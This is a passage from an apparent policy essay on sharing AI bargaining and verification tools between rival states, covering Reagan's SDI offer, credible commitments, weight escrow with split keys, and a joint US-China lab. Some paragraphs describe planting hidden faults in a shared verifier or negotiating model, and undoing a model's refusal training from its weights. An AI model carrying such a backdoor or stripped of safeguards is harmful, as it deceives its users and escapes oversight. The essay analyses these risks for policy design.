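Verification tools could also reveal a coming power shift early enough to act on it. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argued in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in military power rather than from economic growth. Political Violence at a Glance gives Japan and Germany in the 1980s as examples of growth without such a decision. Their economies grew quickly relative to the American economy, but neither country built a powerful military, and the United States never saw them as a threat to its security.

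New weapons take time to build, so the threat of attack can deter a build-up that a rival can see. A state that can hide its build-up may be tempted to finish the weapons before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro used this reasoning to explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 for fear of a weapons programme that turned out not to exist.

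A lead in AI tools also comes from deliberate investment, so the theory should apply to it, though rivals would have less time to react. A government may need many years to build a nuclear weapon, but a better system for finding launchers might go from training to use within months. Its development is also harder to monitor. Delaney observed in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images can give a fair idea of a data centre's capacity, but that it is far harder to tell from a distance which algorithms it runs and what the resulting AI can do. Monitoring inside the data centre, with the leader's consent, could provide that information.

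Delaney thought that more such shared knowledge would probably make war less likely. He was not sure, because a country that learns more about a rival's AI may become more worried, depending on what it believed beforehand. In the longer game of the previous section, a sudden rise of more than about 0.16 in the leader's chance of winning gave the laggard a reason to attack. If the true rise will be either 0.05 or 0.5, a laggard that thinks the two equally likely expects an average rise of 0.275, so it attacks. If it knew the true figure, it would attack only if the rise were 0.5, which would halve the risk of war. A laggard that gives the larger rise only a 10% chance expects an average rise of 0.095, so it does not attack. Learning the true figure would raise that laggard's risk of war from zero to 10%.

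The Debs and Monteiro result shows how to avoid the second case. A leader that knows the laggard would see a large rise in the leader's power coming can choose a small rise instead. It can do so only if inspections start before it has made investments it cannot or will not reverse, so late monitoring is the most likely to cause alarm. Even when everything works, inspection gives the rival some control over how fast the leader develops its own technology, because the leader holds back for fear of an attack.

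The laggard also has to be willing to change its mind. In a response to Debs and Monteiro on the blog Duck of Minerva, quoted by a commenter at Political Violence at a Glance, the political scientist David Lake asked where the uncertainty about Iraq had been, since everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. In early March 2003, UN nuclear inspectors reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the invasion began within two weeks. If Lake is right, better monitoring would have added little, because Washington already had the inspectors' findings and did not accept them.

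### What the leader risks

A model that negotiates well can usually do other things too. The language models in these experiments can also write software and analyse intelligence reports, and the laggard's army could use the same weights for those tasks. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) noted in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and that this complicates arms control because states do not want to lose the civilian ones. A leader sharing its tools would have the opposite difficulty, because it would want to pass on the peaceful use and withhold the military one.

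Sharing a narrow tool that does one job looks feasible for much verification work but less promising for bargaining. A program that checks electricity records against a declared number of missile factories has few other uses, although a launcher detector would still help with targeting. When Zhu and colleagues tested six sizes of the same Qwen model, the larger ones got better prices as both buyers and sellers, which suggests that bargaining skill grows with general ability. A model limited to negotiation might therefore be too weak to close the gap.

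Remote access protects the leader better, because the weights never leave its servers. It works best when neither side needs to hide the data from the other, as with commercial satellite images of a declared base. It is close to useless for preparing a negotiating position unless the laggard has some assurance that the leader cannot read what it types.

Sharing could also speed up the rival's own AI research. Engineers can retrain a model if they have its weights, and even with only remote access they can train a new model on its answers. The leader could limit the damage by sharing a model no better than the open ones the rival can already download, and adding the experience that makes it useful. The negotiator that Kong and colleagues built improved by 15 points with no change to its underlying model. A library of tested treaty drafts, with notes on how each worked out, might similarly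 help the rival's diplomats while teaching its AI researchers very little. This would narrow the gap but not close it, because the leader would still have the better model.

A laggard with its own copy of a verifier could practise deceiving it. For example, it could photograph a camouflaged launcher, run the picture through the program, and rearrange the netting until the program no longer raises an alarm. The leader might keep a few sensors or a newer version in reserve to catch this, but the laggard could not check the evidence they produced, so once again only one side would accept the findings. Surprise visits by human inspectors avoid that problem, but they let a rival's officials into military bases.

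Those visits raise the oldest objection to verification. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) asked why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, when a deal would spare them all the expense. Their main answer was that monitoring transparent enough to show compliance may also endanger the state being inspected. Saddam Hussein, for example, had reason to fear that inspectors searching for banned weapons would also record where his other weapons were, and that Iraq's enemies would use the information. The Belfer Center's announcement of a later seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, describes the same problem, that monitoring an agreement can also reveal a state's other capabilities or targets.

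An AI system that compares power use with truck movements to count launchers will also infer where the radars are and when the crews change over. But an AI auditor could delete that information afterwards, which a human inspector could not do. The confidential monitoring that Forethought sketched is therefore the best answer to Coe and Vaynman's problem, but it depends on software and hardware that both armies trust, and nobody has built these yet.

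The side that is behind in AI may have more to lose from inspection than the leader. A weaker military often survives because its rival does not know where its missiles are. Its generals might turn down a free copy of the leader's verification tools if accepting it meant opening their own bases to inspection.

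## Why a promise of access is hard to believe

A laggard that wanted the tools would still have to decide whether the leader would actually share them. In the closest precedent, Ronald Reagan repeatedly offered in the 1980s to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme into stopping nuclear missiles in flight. Soviet leaders feared that a country with a working shield could strike first and then block the few missiles that survived to retaliate. No such shield existed yet, so their fear was about a future shift in power. Reagan responded by promising to share the shield with them.

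According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), Ronald Reagan told Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva on 20 November 1985 that whichever side developed a workable missile defence would share it, so that neither could threaten the other. He also proposed opening the laboratories so that Soviet scientists could confirm that the research was not producing offensive weapons. Gorbachev would agree to open laboratories only after a ban on space weapons. He questioned whether Reagan was sincere about sharing, since the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies.

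Just before that, Gorbachev had asked Reagan more than once why he would not believe the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan replied that nobody could tell the American people to rely on his personal faith rather than on a sound defence. By the same standard, Gorbachev had no reason to rely on Reagan's promise.

Reagan made the same case to his own officials. At a White House meeting in February 1986 he reminded them of the "principle of sharing SDI at the deployment stage", according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on another discussion says he had in mind that both countries would first continue their research. When the time came to decide on deployment, they would share what they knew, watch each other's tests, and deploy on the basis of eliminating their intercontinental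 missiles. One participant in that discussion said the key aim was to "lock in" SDI for later administrations, so the treaty would also have protected the American programme from Reagan's successors.

At Reykjavik, on 11 October 1986, Reagan offered to agree at once to a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of strategic defence, together with the elimination of ballistic missiles. According to the American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev replied late that afternoon that he could not take the President seriously about sharing. The United States would not give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", he said, and he did not expect it to be more willing to share high technology. Reagan said he would give up the defence project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev answered that he did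 not think the President knew what the project contained.

The next day the two leaders nearly agreed to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI testing to laboratories for that period and Reagan refused. Reagan repeated that the Soviet side could have the defence if it wanted it. But neither of the two American drafts in the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) on that final session has a clause on sharing. Both leave each country free to deploy defences after ten years.

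Gorbachev had good reason for doubt. According to Blanton and Savranskaya, in *Reykjavik*, no member of Reagan's cabinet believed that the United States could or would share SDI. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser in Geneva, later wrote that military and intelligence officials would never have agreed to open laboratories. Yet Blanton and Savranskaya think that Reagan meant what he said, and that Gorbachev came to see him as sincere about abolishing nuclear weapons and perhaps even about sharing. Reagan's sincerity did not make the promise much safer to rely on, because, as Gorbachev told the Politburo after the summit, the President was "not free in his decisions".

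### What the offer lacked

The offer set no date for sharing, which would begin when the shield was ready to deploy. Reagan admitted in the final session that the United States might never build it, for instance because of the cost. Under his last draft, deployment could not start until the end of 1996, almost eight years after he had to leave office.

Reagan's offer to share missile defenses also had no mechanism for carrying it out. He spoke at various times of sharing the research, the system and its benefits, which could mean anything from a set of blueprints to a promise of American protection. Nobody specified who would hand over what, or how Soviet engineers could confirm that what they received was genuine. The offer also set no penalty for breaking it. If the United States had built the shield and refused to share it, the Soviet Union could have started making missiles again, but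 it would already have scrapped the ones it had.

American export policy also contradicted the offer. The United States and its allies had restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc since the late 1940s, and in 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop even European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Washington would face the same objection if it offered verification software to China while limiting Chinese firms' access to advanced chips. To make its offer believable, a leader could start by relaxing controls on something less sensitive.

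Reagan's offer to share also depended on eliminating ballistic missiles, and American negotiators in Vienna withdrew the proposal to ban them on 5 November, less than four weeks after the summit. American allies, the military and much of the foreign policy establishment had been astonished that Reagan was ready to abandon nuclear deterrence.

The comparison with AI tools is imperfect. SDI did not yet work in 1986, and Blanton and Savranskaya observed that it still did not work more than twenty years later, whereas a laggard could try out a finished AI tool on its own test cases the day it arrived. The Soviet Union also had little use for a shield of its own, while a laggard in AI would probably want the tools. Gorbachev said that his country would respond differently, and Soviet scientists had told him that decoys and extra launchers would defeat the American system cheaply.

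The talks collapsed over testing, so it is impossible to know whether a better offer of sharing would have saved them. The Soviet Union did not go to war even though it disbelieved the offer, so a failed promise of this kind does not have to lead to an attack.

### Keeping the letter of the promise

The leader could sign a treaty to give the laggard access to its bargaining and verification tools for ten years, honour the wording, and still keep nearly all of its advantage. No one seems to have catalogued the ways of doing this, so most of what follows is reasoning from how the tools work.

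The simplest way for the leader to break its promise is to share an inferior version. It might hand over a smaller model under the same name, or a launcher detector trained on a tenth of the images. The laggard can check that this model is better than the open ones it already has, but it can't tell how far the model falls short of the leader's own unless both run side by side on images that neither government chose alone.

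Even that test fails if the leader keeps its best system secret. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a rival would need to know it has seen every highly capable system. To rule out secret data centres, it might have to track large amounts of computing power inside the United States.

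The better system might also belong to a company, and the government could then truthfully say that it had shared everything it had. A rival may not accept the distinction between the company and the government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

The leader could also let the updates lapse. A safety review that once took a month might take four, then nine, and each delay would have an innocent explanation that may well be true. If the laggard has only remote access, the leader can wait until a crisis and then cut off that access. By then the laggard's diplomats might have relied on the system for years and be worse off than if they had never used it.

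Hidden faults are harder to find. The leader could train a verifier to ignore any launcher under netting of a particular pattern, and the laggard might run ten thousand tests without ever trying that pattern. A negotiating model's slight tendency to concede too early on shipping rights would be even harder to detect, because a negotiation has no correct answer to compare with the result. Having the weights would help the laggard's engineers look for such faults, but nobody can yet inspect a large model and list everything it will do.

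Finally, the leader could remove the limits on its own copy. The two states might agree, for example, that neither side's verifier will help choose targets. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. The leader would therefore have to show that its copy was safe when inspected and that nobody had altered it since.

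These possibilities also hurt an honest leader, because the laggard may mistake an ordinary bug in the leader's launcher detector for a planted one.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

Patell and Guest wrote about restraint, which means not using an advantage once you have it. A promise to keep sharing tools is a different commitment, but the two difficulties they describe also apply to it.

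One reason to doubt a promise of access is called the power shift problem. A penalty that would hurt the leader today may hardly matter once AI has made it far richer and stronger. If its economy grew tenfold, a fine fixed in today's money would be a tenth as large a share of it. Other governments could threaten to stop trading with a leader that broke its word, but the threat works only while the leader needs their trade. Good behaviour while other countries can still constrain the leader is also weak evidence that it will keep its promise later.

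The other is the type shift problem. Models of signalling usually give each state a fixed "type", which here means how much it would want to exploit a decisive advantage over its rivals, but a government's aims can change when its leaders are replaced or change their minds. A rival may also suspect that the prospect of overwhelming power will itself make an American government more aggressive, and past conduct is a poor guide because no official has ever held that much power. Reagan's offer had this weakness, because later presidents would have had to carry it out. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy can help a little by giving the rival fresh evidence about what the current government wants.

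### Signals that a hostile leader would also send

Governments often try to make a promise believable by attaching a cost to it. Whether this works depends on when the leader incurs the cost and whether it can avoid the cost by keeping its word. Patell and Guest adapted models by the political scientist James Fearon to test several kinds of cost. The numbers here are invented, but the argument follows theirs.

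Suppose a war now would leave each side worse off by 10. An aggressive leader would gain 50 by waiting until its advantage was decisive and then dominating the laggard, while a restrained leader would gain nothing by doing so. The laggard does not know which kind it faces and will attack unless the leader reassures it.

A sunk cost is one the leader pays at the start, whatever it does later. For example, the leader might build an expensive verification centre in a neutral country. A restrained leader would pay up to 10 for the centre, because avoiding war saves it 10. An aggressive leader would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also keep its chance to gain 50. An aggressive leader would therefore build any centre that a restrained one would, so the laggard learns nothing about the leader's intentions from the construction.

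A promise of access is meant to reassure a rival, but the state with the worst intentions has the most to gain from being trusted. This reverses the usual logic of costly signals. Normally, a state that mobilises its army in a crisis shows that it cares about the outcome, because a state that cared less would not go to the expense.

Installment costs are due later and, like sunk costs, must be paid whatever the leader does. In the standard example of a nuclear base in an allied country, building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. For the verification centre, the installments might be ten years of salaries and electricity. An aggressive leader would accept these bills for the same reason it paid for the building. Once its advantage is decisive, it owes the money whether or not it dominates the laggard, so the bills don't affect its choice.

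Tying hands means arranging to face a penalty only if the promise is broken. With these numbers, a penalty of 50 or more would make even an aggressive leader keep its word, so the laggard could rely on the promise without knowing which kind of leader it faced. Patell and Guest found that such a penalty could expose an aggressive leader only in the odd case where that leader would rather fight at once than hold a decisive advantage and leave it unused. That could happen if it was very afraid of the rival catching up.

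It is hard to find a penalty that large. The usual candidate is the damage to a government's reputation when it breaks a public promise. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment that concluded such damage can make assurances credible, but they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country seemed to gain by it. Voters might well punish a president for keeping a promise to share AI tools with a rival. Reagan told Gorbachev that accepting limits on SDI testing would hurt him badly at home, and giving a rival the country's best AI is unlikely to be more popular.

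Foreign governments could punish the leader only if it still needed their cooperation. The leader would lose something by breaking its promise, because it would rule over resentful neighbours instead of prospering among willing partners, but Patell and Guest think this loss is probably too small to make the promise credible by itself. They are more hopeful about having the leader hand over valuables in advance, which it would forfeit if it cheated.

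### When less reassurance is enough

The picture so far is bleak partly because it assumes the laggard is certain that the leader will win a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest argue that real rivals will be much less sure. Rivals may doubt that any AI system could give one country such an advantage, that the United States is on course to build one that could, or that the United States would use the advantage to destroy them.

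Together, these doubts can make the laggard much easier to reassure. Suppose that it would lose 50 if dominated and 10 in a war, so it attacks only if it puts the chance of being dominated above 20%. If it is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, the leader must convince it that the chance of abuse is below 20%. Now suppose it sees only a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the leader would reach it first if so. Even if the laggard thought the leader 75% likely to abuse its power, it would put the overall chance of being dominated at about 19% and hold back, so a few modest gestures might be enough to prevent an attack.

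The laggard may also expect the leader's advantage to be temporary. The promise would then have to hold only until the laggard caught up, which leaves less time for the leader's government or aims to change.

This is a good reply for now, while nobody knows how far AI will shift the balance of power, but it will get weaker if the leader's systems keep improving and that uncertainty fades. A leader that relied on modest gestures would have to increase them in time, and Patell and Guest warn that it may not learn whether its rival was convinced until it is too late.

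An offer can also remove some of the doubt it relies on. Patell and Guest point out that if the Pentagon published new rules for weapons derived from AI, rivals might conclude that such weapons were on the way. Similarly, a government that offers to share a system for finding hidden launchers reveals that it has one.

### Why it matters that the tools arrive now

A promise of restraint doesn't benefit the rival until the leader is tempted to break it. Sharing tools can provide part of the benefit immediately. If the rival has a working copy of the model weights on its own machines, the leader can't take it back, even after a change of government.

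The leader cannot recover what it gives up in a transfer of this kind, as with any sunk cost, but the transfer also changes the later contest. The proof that sunk costs fail assumes that they leave that contest unchanged, as spending money on a building does. Suppose the transfer narrows the gap enough to cut both the leader's gain from domination and the laggard's loss from 50 to 20. The laggard now has reason to attack only if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 50%, compared with 20% before. An aggressive leader would still make the transfer, because a gain of 20 is better than a war. The laggard therefore learns no more about the leader's intentions than it would from the building, but it is safer whichever kind of leader it faces.

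Early delivery also reduces how much the laggard has to take on trust. In the longer bargaining game described earlier, the laggard has to be at least 86% sure that an offer to close 80% of the shift is real. If the leader delivers half of that at once, in a form the laggard can test, the laggard has to be only about 73% sure of the rest.

This works only for what the leader has delivered. Remote access leaves nothing behind when it ends, so an offer of it is almost entirely a promise. A copy of the weights becomes outdated, and the updates that would keep it useful depend on future governments, with all the difficulties that Patell and Guest describe.

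Losing updates may matter less for bargaining tools than for verification tools. If the two states expect to sign their missile treaty within a year, the laggard needs an equal negotiating system only until then, but it needs a good verifier for as long as the treaty lasts. It could test the verifier it receives by hiding some of its own launchers, in ways the leader does not know about, and seeing whether the system finds them. This test would expose a poor detector, but it might miss a carefully planted fault, and it would not show whether the leader was using a better detector.

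## Holding the tools in escrow

A leader that will not give its tools to a rival outright could deposit them with a third party. In the simplest version, the laggard uses the tools over a remote connection while relations are good, and the third party gives it a copy if the leader cuts off access. This arrangement would specify what event starts the handover and have someone other than the leader carry it out, both of which Reagan's offer lacked.

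Businesses have long used escrow for ordinary software, and several groups have recently proposed ways to keep the weights of advanced AI models in secure or shared custody. None of this work deals with bargaining or verification tools.

### Escrow for ordinary software

A company that buys specialised software usually gets a program it can run but not the source code, the readable text programmers need to repair or change the program. If the supplier goes bankrupt, nobody can fix the program. The supplier therefore deposits the source code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier stops maintaining the program.

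VITA's *Source code escrow*, part of a purchasing manual from Virginia's information technology agency, suggests triggers for release such as the supplier failing to meet an obligation, ending support or upgrades, or showing signs of financial trouble. The supplier must also keep the deposit up to date. The manual recommends checking that the files are readable and the documentation complete, identifying any tools needed for maintenance, building the program from the code, testing it, and confirming that it works once installed. Under the standard terms that the law firm Pinsent Masons describes, the owner has 30 days to make the deposit, and the agent keeps it until a release event occurs or the agreement ends.

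After a release, the customer usually gets limited rights to correct errors and sometimes to continue developing the program for its own use. Some agreements also let it hire the supplier's engineers, because code is hard to maintain without the people who wrote it.

For the launcher detector in the opening example, the deposit would have to include the weights, the program that runs them, test images with known answers, and instructions for preparing the satellite and electricity data. To improve the detector after its release, a laggard would also need the training data and training code, which the leader would probably guard most closely.

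One software arrangement has lasted since 1998. KDE, a community that makes free desktop software, depends on Qt, a commercially owned toolkit for building programs. If the owner stops publishing a free edition, a Norwegian foundation may release Qt under a licence that lets almost anyone use it. The owner and KDE each appoint two members of the foundation's board, and KDE's appointees break ties. The agreement survives a sale or bankruptcy. Nokia bought the original owner and later sold Qt to Digia, which also accepted the terms.

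The Qt promise has outlived several owners, which is encouraging for a laggard worried about the leader's next government. But unlike the Qt foundation, the laggard can't go to court to enforce the promise, so escrow between rivals would have to depend on who physically holds the files and the keys.

### Releasing a copy or hosting the tools

An escrow could promise the laggard its own copy of the weights, or continued use of the tools on a neutral host's computers even if the leader objects. Releasing the weights would be irreversible. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, anyone who has the weights can copy and distribute them without the physical limits that apply to nuclear material. Granting only limited rights, as commercial escrow does, would therefore give the leader little protection, because it could not stop the laggard's army from retraining the model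 for its own purposes.

Hosting keeps the laggard from getting the weights and lets the host refuse forbidden uses, such as choosing targets. The laggard also doesn't need to supply the chips. But it has to trust the host to keep the laggard's questions secret and to resist pressure from the leader.

A small trial has shown that two parties can use a model this way without revealing their secrets to each other. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how OpenMined, a privacy software organisation, ran the trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions it wanted to keep private. Both went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer meant to hide its contents even from the machine's operator. The evaluation then took less than two hours. A laggard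 could enter its minimum terms for the strait in much the same way.

In that trial, however, each party could refuse any computation. This suited two partners, but in an escrow it would let the leader cut off access to the tools, which the arrangement is supposed to prevent. The leader would have to approve the permitted uses once, when it deposited the tools, and then give up its veto.

The enclave would also have to withstand attacks by states. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that even the most advanced enclaves rely on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if an attacker broke into it. They propose a "secure weight module", a device that stores the weights and does all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case. Users could query the model but not extract it. Gekker and colleagues suggest such devices could support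 international verification agreements.

The complete module is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years to develop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it could take many years to secure weights against the most capable states.

Someone must also hold the module's keys. The hardware vendor normally holds them in current enclaves, and a Chinese government would hardly accept an American chip company in that role. The module also would not stop the laggard from training a new model on the answers it receives, which Gekker and colleagues call an open problem for many uses. They also want the module to erase its contents if someone tampers with it. That protects the leader from theft, but a saboteur could then end the laggard's access by attacking the module's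 case, so the host would need modules in more than one place.

### Splitting the key

For a release, the leader can encrypt the weights and give the encrypted file to the laggard on the first day. The file is useless without its key, so the escrow only has to protect the key, a number of about 78 digits. A single holder would be easy to threaten or bribe, but the key can be divided among several holders using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A chosen number of holders can recover the key together, and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

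Suppose that the key is 5 and that any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The leader chooses a random curve that starts at the key, such as

y = 5 + 2x + 3x²,

and gives each holder one point on it. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the values are 10, 21, 38, 61 and 90. Only one curve of this kind passes through any three of the points. The first three holders, for example, see the value rise by 11 and then by 17. The rise grows by 6 at each step, so the one before it must have been 5, and the curve starts at 10 − 5 = 5. Two holders cannot do this, because they could draw such a curve through their two points from any starting value. Real systems replace each value with its remainder after division by a large prime number, which removes small clues that ordinary arithmetic would give away.

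Suppose the leader, the laggard and three neutral states hold one share each, and any three shares open the deposit. If the two rivals agree on a release, they need only one neutral. If the leader objects, the laggard needs two, whether the release is due or the laggard is trying to force the deposit open early. The leader can block a release only by winning over two neutrals, which leaves the laggard with its own share and one other.

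The number of shares required determines which side the arrangement favours. In this table, each neutral independently has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of giving in to improper pressure from a given side.

| Shares needed to open | Chance that the laggard forces an early release | Chance that the leader blocks a proper release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.1% | 27% |

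Requiring three shares out of five protects both sides better than a single neutral agent, which would give in 10% of the time. Most of this benefit disappears if the neutrals are not independent. If one threat to cut off trade would move all three, the risk is back to 10%. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of identity records for AI agents in China, raises the same objection to splitting keys among institutions. The state would in practice appoint the key-holders, so their independence would be "institutional, not mathematical". The study also notes that too few holders may be available when needed. If one neutral lost its share, the laggard would need both of the others, so the leader could block a release by winning over just one of them.

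Cryptographers have partly solved some of the technical problems. The leader could hand out false shares, but holders can check that their shares fit together using a method from 1985. They can also renew their shares regularly without changing the key, so a thief who stole one share this year and two the next could not use them to recover the key.

Shamir's original method also requires someone to assemble the whole key, and that person could keep a copy. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system that lets several organisations adapt an AI model without exposing their data, avoids this by using encryption in which no participant has the full secret key. A large enough group can convert an encrypted message into one that only a chosen recipient can read. Escrow holders could use the same method to release the weights' key to the laggard without learning it. But the working version of *HE-OFT* needs every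 participant to cooperate, which in an escrow would let the leader block the release.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the closest published proposal for sharing custody of weights among states. It describes a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. Nine founding countries, including the United States, would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the proposal, names Shamir's method as one way to do this.

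With nine founders, six would have to agree, so the United States could not open the weights or block the others on its own. This is meant to stop it from seizing control of a project it shares with friendly countries. China could join later but would not be a founder, so it would hold no part of the weights. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible" and presents the plan as work in progress. Sharing custody with an adversary would be even harder than sharing it with friendly countries.

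### How an escrow could fail

The laggard might receive the key in a crisis and find that the detector does not run, because it needs an unusual chip or a data feed that only the leader has. Engineers from the neutral states should run the whole tool before the leader encrypts it. They could test it on the laggard's type of computer, using the same images as the leader's own system, and compare the results. They would also record a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that the laggard could confirm it had received the version they tested. The engineers would find a missing part this way, but they could miss a carefully hidden fault.

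Disputes over the trigger are harder to prevent. If the agreement called for release when the leader "abuses its advantage", the holders could argue for years. They could more easily check whether the remote service had been down for 30 days, or whether an update had arrived by 1 July.

The escrow agreement can also contradict the main agreement. Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner Source Code Escrow Part 2* (2014) warns customers that a supplier's master escrow agreement may define a release event differently from their own contract. Similarly, a missile treaty might let the leader suspend cooperation after a violation, while the escrow agreement treats any suspension as grounds for release.

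A clear trigger is also easier to exploit. If an outage triggers the release of the tools, the laggard could cause one by attacking the servers. The holders would then have to decide who was responsible, probably in the middle of a crisis and with poor evidence. They could correct a wrongful refusal a week later, but they could not reverse a mistaken release. Waiting is harmful too, because the laggard may need the tools that week. One compromise would be for the neutral host to keep the service running while the holders investigate.

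The leader might also put pressure on the host. Patell and Guest discuss escrow mainly as a way to hold valuables that a state would lose by breaking its word. They note that a country with very powerful AI might take its deposit back by force. Encrypted software is safer from this than valuables are, because copies can be kept in many countries, including the laggard's own. A hosted service is more exposed because it depends on chips in particular buildings.

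Economic pressure on the host is more likely than a raid. Switzerland has a long tradition of neutrality, yet it adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022. A host that bought its chips from the leader's companies and sold much of its output in the leader's market would struggle to keep serving the laggard in a serious dispute. The laggard might prefer a host that depends on neither side, but few countries with large data centres are that independent.

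Even a prompt release may not help a laggard that is short of chips. The largest models can take up terabytes, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Loading one copy of a two-terabyte model would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and testing thousands of draft treaties overnight would take many copies. The agreement should therefore also reserve computing time for such a laggard on the neutral host.

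### A deposit that ages

A deposit starts to fall behind as soon as the leader improves its own tools. If capability doubles every T months, a copy that is a months old is behind by a factor of

2^(a/T).

With a doubling time of four months, a six-month-old copy is about 2.8 times behind and a year-old copy is eight times behind.

The need to test each new version limits how much frequent deposits help. Suppose the leader has 30 days to deposit a new version and the neutral engineers take two months to test it. The copy would be three months old when the holders accepted it, and behind by a factor of about 1.7. If versions arrived every six months, the accepted copy would be nine months old just before its replacement was ready, and behind by a factor of nearly five.

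These figures are only an illustration. Published doubling times measure the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need, and many of those tasks are in software. On that scale, a system that is 2.8 times behind can complete a six-hour task when the newest system can complete a 17-hour one. Nobody has measured a doubling time for bargaining skill, and in Liang and Xu's experiments that skill did not always track general ability, so a six-month-old negotiating system might do almost as well as a new one.

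An old verifier could remain useful for years if the leader's launchers and camouflage stayed the same, but it could fail quickly if the leader practised hiding launchers from the deposited version.

The rules on updates therefore matter as much as the trigger. The Qt agreement gives the owner up to 12 months after a release to apply the required free licences, so the owner can make free access considerably worse without stopping it. KDE e.V., the association behind KDE, called changes to what Qt's owner offered a challenge for free-software developers and reported talks within the foundation in *Changes in Qt offering and the KDE Free Qt Foundation* (2020). A year's delay could make an AI deposit nearly worthless, whereas for a software toolkit it is a nuisance.

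Release may not solve this problem. Under VITA's suggested terms, the customer can get the code when the supplier stops providing upgrades. A commercial customer can then hire programmers to take over, but a laggard without the leader's training data or researchers would have more trouble improving the tool. A year later, its copy could have fallen behind by another factor of eight.

### What escrow adds to a promise

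Escrow protects the laggard if the leader later refuses to hand over something it has already deposited. A new president could stop making deposits but could not withdraw the old ones without the holders' help. The leader would also have less reason to cut off remote access, because doing so would give its rival the weights. But escrow does not protect the laggard against a better tool that the leader kept secret.

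In the longer bargaining game, an offer to close 80% of the power shift works only if the laggard is at least 86% sure of it. Suppose the deposit alone would close 60% of the shift, and the laggard is 95% sure that it would get a working copy in time. The laggard then needs to be only about 60% sure of getting the updates that would close the other 20%. If ageing reduced the deposit's contribution to 40%, the laggard would need to be about 77% sure of the rest. These values are invented, but they suggest that a recent, well-tested deposit can make up for a good deal of distrust.

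A laggard would still do better with a copy on its own machines today, because a copy in escrow is no help if war begins before the holders release it. Escrow is most useful when the leader refuses to hand over a copy now but will accept losing control later under stated conditions. It therefore suits verification tools better than a negotiating system that the laggard needs next month.

A mechanism called model locking might help with undeposited tools. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which AI chips encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody can use the finished model outside approved settings unless an outside body grants a key. This is meant to prevent unauthorised deployment, but it could also make deposits automatic. If all the leader's chips worked this way, every new model would already be under the escrow holders' control. The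 leader would then need foreign permission to use its own best systems, and few governments would agree to that. The laggard would also need proof that no unlocked chips existed elsewhere, which nobody can yet guarantee.

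## Building the tools together

Escrow works only if the leader deposits its best tools. If the two states built the tools together from the start, the laggard would have its own engineers in the laboratory and would not have to wait for a deposit.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) make the boldest proposal of this kind in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. The lab would work on advanced AI in general, so negotiating and checking treaties would be only two uses of its work. They propose it partly to remove a lagging country's motive for a preventive attack.

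### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib first considered disarmament. The United States and Russia could cut their missile launchers under the New START treaty and spend the money on something else. But a country that gave up advanced AI would also give up the medicines, inventions and wealth it expects from AI, so Goldstein and Salib thought neither rival would agree. A model costs almost nothing to copy, however, and the leading country can bring its rival level at once by sharing its own. They saw that a simple promise to exchange models would fail, because either country could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one.

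They proposed merging a leading laboratory from each country, for instance OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one they jokingly called OpenSeek. It would combine the two companies' staff, knowledge and intellectual property. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, so it could offer the best pay and soon own more computing power than anyone else. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power for running the models.

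Goldstein and Salib called the equal split of computing power perhaps the most ambitious part. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Splitting all of it equally would require the United States to give up about 45% of what it has. The United States could instead help China add nine times as much as it has now, which would nearly double the world's supply. Either step would require Washington to reverse its chip controls.

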